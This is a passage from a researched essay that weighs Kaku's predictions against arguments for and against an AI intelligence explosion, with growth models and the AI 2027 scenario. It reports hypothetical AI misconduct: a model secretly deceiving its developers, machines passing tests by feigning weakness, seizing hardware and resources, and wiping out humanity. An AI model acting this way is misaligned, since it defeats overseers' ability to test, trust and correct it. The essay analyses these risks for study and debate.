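The internet has spread as Kaku expected. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, counted about 2 billion users in 2010 and about 6 billion in 2025. In 2005 he wrote that any state that tried to ban the internet "would be laughed at", but governments can control it without a permanent ban. The digital-rights group Access Now recorded 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, and China filters foreign websites for more than a billion people.

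His economic examples have fared worse. The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, though Croatia had joined in 2013 and five more countries have adopted the euro since 2010. The United States, Canada and Mexico replaced NAFTA with a new agreement in 2020, and in 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on many goods from both neighbors. Trade across these borders is still enormous, but governments have shown that they can reverse integration.

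Popular culture supports him better. South Korean music and television have found audiences on every continent, so the shared youth culture is no longer mostly American. Sport shows both of his trends. The 2026 football World Cup had 48 teams, up from 32 in 2010, but Russia could not enter qualifying because FIFA had suspended its teams over the invasion of Ukraine.

Most political measures have moved in the opposite direction from what Kaku expected. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies were in the majority. About 72% of the world's people lived in them. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state that year, the most since its records began in 1946. Internet use roughly tripled while these measures worsened.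 This shows that connecting people is not enough to make them tolerant or peaceful, though it doesn't prove that the internet caused the decline.

Governments can still agree on common dangers without the most powerful country. In January 2025, the United States ordered its withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. That May, the organization's remaining members adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, and a treaty to protect life in the high seas came into force in January 2026. Such agreements would do much less to control AI, however, if the absent country were the one building the most capable machines.

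### A reply on Kaku's behalf

Kaku could answer that fifteen years is too short to test a forecast that covers a century. An observer in 1942 would have seen little sign of the United Nations or of a common market between France and Germany, yet both existed by 1958. Kaku also predicted a backlash, so recent nationalism doesn't surprise him. But if both cooperation and resistance to it count as signs of the transition to Type I, almost any news will fit the theory, and the theory then gives little reason to be optimistic.

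Kaku has a better answer to Ogburn. The lag in factory law lasted about forty years, and Kaku expects human-level machines to be most of a century away. If these machines also improve in small steps, lawmakers can learn from accidents with weak machines before strong ones exist. Institutions can lag behind engineers as long as they catch up before a mistake becomes irreversible.

Kaku's case for safe machines doesn't require a planetary culture either. Airlines from hostile countries follow common air traffic rules because a collision would hurt everyone. If only a few countries and companies can build advanced machines, they could agree on a shut-off device even while disagreeing about religion, trade and democracy. The caveman principle may even help, because people who prefer human company are likely to demand protection from machines they distrust. That demand would be strongest for robots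 in homes and hospitals. It would have less effect on a weapon an army develops in secret, or a system a company uses only in its own laboratory, because the public would have no chance to refuse it.

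## The case for an intelligence explosion

Kaku's remedies depend on AI improving slowly enough that people have time to test a shut-off chip on machines they can still outwit. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion can accept that progress has been slow so far, but they expect it to speed up sharply once machines take over AI research.

### Good's argument and its condition

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described the explosion several years before his best-known paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought the explosion could end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and wanted people to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) hoped there would eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

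In the 1965 paper, Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design machines better than people can. He said people would then no longer need to invent anything, but only if the machine was docile enough to help them control it.

Later writers often drop that condition. *The Singularity* (2010), by the philosopher David Chalmers, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Yudkowsky, both end their quotation just before it. Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* points out that writers also tend to omit the opening sentence of Good's paper, which claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good later changed his mind. In a 1998 autobiographical note, quoted in James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction",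 because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

Good's 1965 argument is weakest in its claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine better than people at design could build a better successor, but each generation might be a smaller improvement than the one before. Good gave no reason to rule this out.

### Chalmers's premises and his defeaters

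Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument whose premises a critic can deny one at a time:

1. People will build AI, which here means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.
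4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

He allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. That is close to Kaku's date, and the two men disagree mainly about what would happen after human-level AI arrives.

Chalmers supports the first premise with evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise depends on the method they use. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't make the children cleverer by getting better at reproduction. The makers of a learning program, however, can usually improve its algorithm or train it for longer.

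The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off only about 21% above where it began. Both cases satisfy Good's premise that machines can design better machines.

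Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argues that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This is thin evidence, since Turing was also building on other people's work and was looking for a first breakthrough rather than a later one. Chalmers himself regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind.

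The argument can be restated without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable quantity, which some critics doubt. It needs only one ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that matter, such as science or warfare. Without that link, programs might get better and better at writing programs without improving at anything else, and the explosion would matter little outside computing.

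Every step of Chalmers's argument also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as nuclear war or an energy shortage. Others are motives. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, because their designers made them reluctant or because they saw no benefit in being replaced.

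Chalmers thinks that if an intelligence explosion fails to happen, the most likely reason is motivation, so people might be able to avoid a singularity by choice. But he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. Cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, with whom he discussed the question, agreed that the United States government would not try to stop AI+ because it would fear that a foreign power would build it first.

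### How fast the loop could run

"Within decades" leaves room for a slow change or a fast one. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a general formula for the speed:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, human engineers supply nearly all the effort, so optimization power grows only as fast as companies can hire. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort itself. If its recalcitrance then stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. Growth slows to a linear pace only if recalcitrance rises as fast as the system's ability.

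Nobody has a direct measure of recalcitrance, so the formula helps frame the question but can't answer it. A year earlier, Yudkowsky had described the same problem as one of investment, asking how much extra thought a machine gets back when it invests thought in improving its own thinking.

He illustrated the possible answers with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, though he warned that the comparison was not evidence about AI. The reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Fermi let k reach 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. It rose this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled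 every tenth of a second.

Delay therefore matters as much as the size of the return, so a software loop could run much faster than one that needs new chip factories. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle" when k is below one and an "intelligence combustion" when k is slightly above one. In a combustion, AI speeds up the world economy and people have some chance to react. He reserves "intelligence explosion" for large returns that come quickly.

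Yudkowsky bases his expectation of an intelligence explosion on human evolution. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors under roughly constant pressure, and he sees no sign in the record that later gains required exponentially more pressure. A machine could also use its growing intelligence to redesign itself, which those ancestors could not do, so its progress would accelerate. He predicts that a self-improving machine will either stall early or improve explosively, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. His argument assumes that further gains become harder for engineers at a rate similar to the one evolution faced, although he acknowledges that the two rates are almost certainly different.

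### A model with one unknown

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if machines did all AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. In its simplest example, an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, they take three months and then 4.5 months, so progress slows. If they take only three papers and then 4.5, they take 1.5 months and then about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up in this second case, even though each doubling still takes more papers than the last, because the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed.

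A single number, r, captures this contest. It is how many times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is the software level and E is all the research done so far, then:

S is proportional to E^r

To double S, the researchers must therefore multiply E by 2^(1/r). It follows that each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile, twice as many researchers are at work, because research effort per month is proportional to S. The time for each doubling, divided by the time for the previous one, is:

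2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The table gives the months needed for each of the first five doublings and the total time for ten doublings, which would make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 years |
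| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | About 510 years |

When r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.707 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into 6 / (1 − 0.707), or about 20.5, months. When r is 1, software doubles every six months forever, which corresponds to constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

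Research can get harder even when r is above 1. When r is 2, for example, each doubling takes about 41% more research than the one before. Because the workforce also doubles each time, an explosion requires only that this increase stay below 100%, a weaker condition than critics sometimes suppose.

An r below 1 doesn't guarantee a calm transition either. Forethought considers an r of 0.7 with a first doubling that takes only one month, because a large workforce of machines has just started on the problem. Later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress keeps slowing, software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year. With an r of 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Present estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so we can't predict from the model alone whether progress will speed up or slow down.

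### Where the curve stops

Software can't become infinitely efficient, because any task must require some minimum number of calculations and a given set of chips can do only so many a second. As software approaches that limit, r falls towards zero because there is less left to improve. The 20.5 months in the example are therefore how long software would take to get close to the limit if r stayed at 2 until then, not the time until anything becomes infinite.

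An intelligence explosion matters only if the limit on AI ability is far above human ability. Forethought thinks it is, because humans are probably the first animals clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible. It also expects that training the first fully automated researchers will take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so AI learning could become considerably more efficient.

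Other limits could take effect sooner. A fixed number of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run to test their ideas. Training a leading model can take months, and as Ord argued, a minimum time for each round prevents a mathematical singularity. Forethought replies that better software reduces the computation that experiments and training need. After a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, for example, a developer could cut training time to a third and still put a tenfold gain into a better model. If developers kept doing this, training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

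*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds such a limit to the model, along with an estimate of how much research would speed up when machines took it over. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at only about 20%. Their central forecast is therefore dramatic but much less than an overnight change. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

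### Three reasons to expect a jump

In the model, growth is smooth even when r is 2, so anyone with access to the data would see each doubling take less time than the last. Predicting a discontinuous takeoff requires other arguments, which could hold even if r were below 1.

One argument is based on a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about four times as large, and the two species share most of their design, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. A fairly small change in a mind's design seems to have produced an enormous change in what it could do. If the same is true of AI, a modest improvement in design could take a machine from unimpressive to superhuman with little in between.

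However, much of the human advantage may have come from culture. A person raised alone in a forest would not build a spacecraft either. Once human ancestors could pass on what they learned, knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, and this gain may be possible only once. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is hard to divide the credit between cleverer individuals and accumulated knowledge. Today's language models already learn from a large share of what people have written, so they may have received much of this gain without a sudden takeoff.

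A second argument is that one key insight may be missing. Bostrom imagines a program that lacks only the last piece it needs for general intelligence. Until somebody supplies that piece, improvements to the other parts have little visible effect. Then the whole system starts working, and it may pass the human level without stopping. Yudkowsky adds that a single project might make the discovery and keep it secret. Such a jump is possible but hard to test for in advance, because there is little evidence that an insight is missing until somebody finds it.

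The third argument concerns spare computing power, which writers often call a hardware overhang. If people discover how to build an intelligent machine only after fast computers have become common, the new method can run on all of them at once. The machine could rent or steal access to more hardware without waiting for anyone to manufacture it.

Modern AI has a version of this overhang, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Copies of the first model able to do AI research could therefore do the work of a very large research staff almost as soon as training finished. The effect would be smaller if early models had to think for a long time. If a model needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's work,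 ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Why control might fail

A fast takeoff could turn out well or badly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that a controlled intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously, while an uncontrolled one could destroy everything we value. Yudkowsky also thinks the result depends on the machine's goals. He expects these to be dangerous unless its designers solve a difficult problem, because a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more materials and no interference from people. The machine could therefore take what people need to live even if it didn't hate them.

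People could try to correct a machine with bad goals, but an explosion would leave them little time. Suppose r is 2 and a government notices the acceleration after a year, when software is about six times better than at the start. If passing a law takes eight months, the software will by then be more than 1,000 times better than at the start, provided it hasn't reached its limits, and the law will have been designed for very different machines.

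A small lead could also become decisive. The essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that a machine that improves itself gains a compounding advantage over its rivals, and that outsiders might not notice at first because the machine needs few new resources. Yudkowsky imagines that a project only seven days ahead could shut down or restrict its competitors.

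The r model shows when this could happen. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one a week behind the other, and the first doubling takes six months. With an r of 1, the leader's software is always about 3% better, which is too little to dominate anyone. With an r of 2, the difference starts at about 2%, but when the leader is one day from the end of the series, its software is 64 times better. Physical limits would probably intervene before that day, so a seven-day lead would be decisive only if those limits are very distant. A lead of several months could be decisive with much less extreme growth.

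The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project would get so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky debated the question online in late 2008, using the word "foom" for a very rapid rise. Hanson pictured many projects trading their improvements, which would let laggards catch up, much as poorer countries grow by adopting technology from richer ones. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees could not catch up with human ancestors because useful genes did not pass between the species. Whether AI projects are more like countries or species depends partly on how well they keep secrets, and Yudkowsky allows that policy could make the difference.

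Forethought expects an intelligence explosion based on software alone to concentrate power in a single company or country. One that also needed better chips and more factories would spread power more widely, because many countries and industries help make chips.

The remaining reason to expect failure is that people may not get a second try. This argument is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but the book argues that the first serious failure with a superintelligence could kill the people who would have learned from it. Developers can practice on weaker machines, though a method that works on a machine that can't escape may fail on one that can. The book compares this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but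 can't bring back for repairs after launch.

The comparison is weaker if machines improve in the small steps Kaku expects. If ability jumps, or if a machine behaves well in tests because it knows it is weak, earlier checks are much less useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk justifies an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Their book covers recursive self-improvement only briefly, because a machine could be dangerous enough even if only people improved it.

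### A dated scenario and a crowded decade

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the most detailed account of an intelligence explosion in April 2025. Their scenario, *AI 2027*, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain month by month. They considered 2027 a plausible year for the main events, though some of them expected a later date.

OpenBrain concentrates on automating its own research. In early 2026, its AI helps it make algorithmic progress 50% faster than human researchers would alone. In March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any person. The copies equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but overall progress is only about four times as fast, because coding is not the only bottleneck. By September, a new model is better than any person at AI research as a whole.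 Its 300,000 copies make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

The company then finds evidence that this model is deceiving it and working towards goals of its own. A Chinese competitor, which has stolen an earlier model, is about two months behind. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee overseeing the project lets it continue, partly because it fears losing the race, and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows the project down, replaces the model with one it can monitor more easily, and keeps control, though a small group of people then holds extraordinary power.

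*AI 2027* is a story, so its detail makes it easier to check but no more likely to be true. Each event depends on earlier ones, so a delay at any stage would push back everything after it. Its two endings illustrate Chalmers's point about defeaters. The technology is the same in both until the committee votes, and the slower ending depends on officials being willing to give up part of a two-month lead.

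Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. It focuses less on a single machine taking over than on the problems governments would have to deal with in quick succession: new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that use AI to stay in power, a race for resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. Even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, institutions that took forty years to adapt to factory accidents would have only a few years to adapt to all of these problems.

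## The case that progress will stay gradual

Critics of the explosion forecasts have two independent doubts. Some doubt that AI research done by machines would keep speeding itself up. Others, such as Christiano, accept that it might but doubt that machine ability would jump above its earlier trend.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves answered Kurzweil in 2011 with an article called *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They thought a singularity might happen one day but would be "a very long time coming" (quoted in *Existential risk from AI*). According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought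 nobody would manage this by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

Their "complexity brake" is a reason to expect brain science to slow down as it advances. The closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so each further step in understanding gets harder, according to the passage in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Kaku also expects the brain to delay engineers, but he attributes much of the delay to cost and size, problems that more money could ease. More money would help less with the growing complexity that scientists find as they study the brain.

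Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Events have since supported a different reply, because developers have built language models that write programs and solve hard mathematical problems, even though they lacked a detailed theory of the brain and couldn't fully explain how the models work. The complexity brake is therefore much weaker as an argument about brains.

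AI progress could still stay gradual if each improvement takes more work than the one before, but the work required would have to rise quickly. In Forethought's model, progress keeps accelerating unless each doubling of software efficiency takes at least twice as much research as the last.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet regards a brain as one piece of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment, rather than the brain, now limits what people can achieve, and that most human intelligence lies in civilization rather than in individual brains. If so, doubling the power of a machine's "brain" alone would produce much less than double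 the results.

In the interview *François Chollet*, Chollet says that self-improving systems exist but typically don't improve explosively, because improving one part turns another part into the bottleneck. His example is science. Scientists use their discoveries to make better instruments and methods, yet in his view scientific progress has not been exponential.

Yudkowsky replied nine days after the essay appeared, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had accused believers of treating intelligence as an almost supernatural power over one's surroundings. Yudkowsky called that a good description of how a human looks to a chimpanzee, and added that the civilization of 2017 could look like magic to people in 1517. The second comparison helps Chollet at least as much, because people in 1517 had the same brains as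 we do and lacked only our civilization. The chimpanzee comparison supports Yudkowsky better, because a chimpanzee raised in a modern city still doesn't learn physics.

Yudkowsky also mentioned programs that had recently improved very quickly at Go without redesigning themselves. Go suits machines unusually well because a program can create its own experience by playing millions of games against itself, whereas a program that studies a disease has to wait for cells to grow. AI research falls in between, since a computer can test a piece of code in seconds but may need months to train a large model.

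Kaku asked whether a robot's copy would be smarter "or just faster" and left the question open. On Chollet's view, even a smarter copy would gain little until its surroundings improved too. This objection would still matter if human-level machines arrived next year.

### The slowest task

Economists have made the bottleneck argument more exact. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 days of programming and analysis and ten days of waiting for an experiment. If machines make the programming and analysis instant, the project still takes ten days. It goes ten times as fast, and no further improvement in the machines' programming will make it go any faster. More generally, if machines do a share p of the work s times as fast as before:

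speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work machines do | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 100 times as fast | Machines instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. They describe a "weak link" economy, in which total output Y depends on the amount X that people or machines produce of each task:

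Y = (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ is below 0

ρ measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. When ρ is −1, unlimited output on 90% of tasks raises the total tenfold, as in the example. When ρ is −0.5, tasks replace one another more easily, and the same change raises the total a hundredfold. At −2, it raises the total only about threefold. Using the argument to set a ceiling on growth therefore requires knowing both ρ and the share of slow tasks.

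Aghion and his co-authors use the history of computing as evidence. The wartime Colossus computer carried out about 500,000 operations a second in 1943, while the fastest machine of 2016 carried out 90 million billion, more than 100 billion times as many. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. People still needed electricity, for instance, and thermodynamics limits how efficient a power plant can become.

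This is a stronger argument than Kaku's, which is that progress will slow because Moore's law will end and chips will stop improving. The economists explain why enormous improvements in chips did so little to speed up everything else.

Their paper also shows how an explosion could happen. If machines took over every research task, the level of technology A would grow as follows:

rate of change in A = A^(1+φ)

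When φ is above 0, A becomes infinite in a finite time. That condition is the same as r being above 1 in Forethought's model, because φ equals 1 − 1/r. The paper also describes cases in which growth explodes even when machines do only some of the tasks, as long as tasks can replace one another easily enough.

The economists then give reasons why explosive growth might not happen. Some essential task may resist automation. Good ideas may run out, and getting better at finding them wouldn't increase the supply. Physical laws may also limit a task that matters to everything else. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, the model can produce steady growth with no explosion. In one simulation, machines end up doing nearly every task, but people still earn about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

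Forecasters of an explosion can reply that the last 10% of the work will not stay slow. Companies have most to gain from automating whatever holds up the rest, and if they reduce the slow part from 10% to 1%, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Even a tenfold speedup would mean ten years of progress in one year, about the level that Davidson and Houlden gave only a 20% chance of exceeding.

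In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones accepts that US growth, which has been about 2% a year for 150 years, may accelerate, but expects weak links to slow the acceleration. In the fastest scenario of a related paper, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor forecasts at least 30% by then, because they expect automation to come sooner. At 13%, an economy doubles in under six years, and at 30% in under three.

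Coey (2025) points out in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that AI could transform broad sectors while overall growth stays modest, because spending shifts towards the sectors that improve least. The danger from AI could also increase without rapid economic growth. For example, a machine could become extremely good at designing weapons while the price of services such as haircuts held growth down.

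### Hanson and Christiano on the jump

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that a mind's ability comes mostly from a large stock of knowledge and many modest methods rather than one deep insight. He therefore expected rival projects to trade improvements instead of one racing ahead alone.

Hanson still predicted a turbulent future. He expected the first human-level machines to be uploads, which are detailed copies of human brains running on computers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about such a world, the economy doubles roughly every month.

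In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander thinks uploads look less likely now because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. The success of language models partly supports both sides of the old debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Developers train the models with fairly general methods, as Yudkowsky would expect, but on an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect.

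In Alexander's account, Christiano then became the leading gradualist with his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds". Christiano argues that a worse version of a machine is easier to build than a better one and nearly as useful. Somebody will therefore build and sell the worse version first, and the world will have changed a great deal before superintelligence arrives. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

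By the same reasoning, he argues that a weaker machine will improve itself slowly before any machine can do so quickly. He answers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees by arguing that evolution never selected apes for their ability to do science, so that ability appeared suddenly, as a side effect. Developers deliberately make their machines useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

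Christiano wanted a definition of "slow takeoff" that people could check. According to AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. To double in four years, output must grow by about 19% a year, roughly six times its present rate. Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" only for one that takes decades or centuries, so he would call most of Christiano's slow takeoffs "moderate".

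*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows how suddenly such a change could appear in economic statistics. In its example, people produce 100 units every year, and AI adds output that triples every year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI output | 1.2 | 3.7 | 11 | 33 | 100 | 300 |
| Total output | 101 | 104 | 111 | 133 | 200 | 400 |
| Growth in the total | – | 2.4% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% |

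Output almost doubles between years 1 and 5 and doubles again in year 6, so this history is a borderline case of a slow takeoff. A government that watched only total output would see nothing unusual in year 2, though the economy would be almost four times as large four years later. An official who tracked AI output separately would have seen it tripling from the start.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this online in September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano as expecting a world that "already looks pretty crazy" by the time machines reach human level, and Yudkowsky as expecting a sudden change of phase. Machines could take control before their effect on the economy became large. Alexander made this point by joking that economic output would be a fine measure if someone could put a price on what the machines built after wiping out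 humanity.

Christiano agrees with Kaku that weaker machines will serve as a warning, and his reason is better. He expects the warning because companies will want to sell whatever they can already build, while Kaku assumes that machines will pass through the same levels of intelligence as animals. But Christiano's definition allows only a few years to act on the warning, not the decades Kaku hopes for.

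### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known recent case for gradual change. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, not a new, superintelligent species. They expect AI to transform work, but over "decades, not months or years", as Narayanan put it in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026).

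*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into four stages that move at different speeds. In his slides, Narayanan illustrates them with programming. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. A company turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early users try it, for example by making simple apps. Finally, people and organizations adapt to it, which can take longest because it may require new laws or agreement among many parties. Air traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

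Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. But the guide reports that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. The example shows that adoption can be slow, but also that a product change can remove much of the barrier to use almost at once.

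Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that ability differs from power. A machine's power depends on what people let it do, what data it can get, and which laws and institutions stand in its way. Because these limits lie outside the machine, it can't remove them by improving its own design. They therefore think recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence.

They also doubt that machines will surpass people by a wide margin at many real tasks. For example, they predict that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools, because much of the remaining error is irreducible. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objected that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savanna to have produced the best possible forecasters. They answered that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, so better AI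 can also make people better forecasters. This answer holds as long as people using AI forecast better than AI alone.

The more serious problem is that slow adoption may not slow the loop in which AI improves AI. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain improves its models mostly in private, where many of the ordinary barriers to adoption don't exist. The remaining limits, such as chips and experiments, would have to keep progress gradual.

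*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The early years of a steep curve and a shallow one can look alike. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 AI as Normal Technology lecture, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

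Like Kaku, they think society will have time to adapt. Kaku attributes slow adoption to human nature, which he says has not changed since we were cavemen. They attribute it to particular laws, habits and outdated systems, which is a more useful explanation because a government can look for the one causing a delay. Their explanation also allows that a barrier could fall quickly.

### Resilience or restriction

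The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of jobs but not their confidence about safety. They replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They agree that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against criminals, so they rely instead on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

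In practice, governments would help schools, hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their computer systems, reward experts who report flaws, and screen orders for synthetic biological material. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that computer security improved this way after the first internet worms, although the transition was painful.

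They think that restricting access to AI would be more burdensome and less effective. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The main techniques of AI, however, are public, and they estimate that rivals can match the leading models within months. They accept that even a delay of a few months may help defenders prepare. To restrict access for longer, a government might have to license models and control what researchers publish.

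Resilience is a good answer to attacks that society can recover from, but not to the fear of Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody would survive the first failure. Resilience also takes time and money, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States government is bad at the patient coordination it requires. Like Kaku, they are wary of heavy regulation, but they don't share his faith that the industry can police itself. They support rules on transparency and auditing, as well as public spending on defense.

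### Sceptics in late 2026

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to become self-sustaining. He still expects extremely rapid progress, and says he could be wrong, as earlier forecasters were when they underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, thinks the dispute may matter little in practice, because the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

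Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence across every field. This challenges the link between one self-improving ability and all the others, which Chalmers's argument needs.

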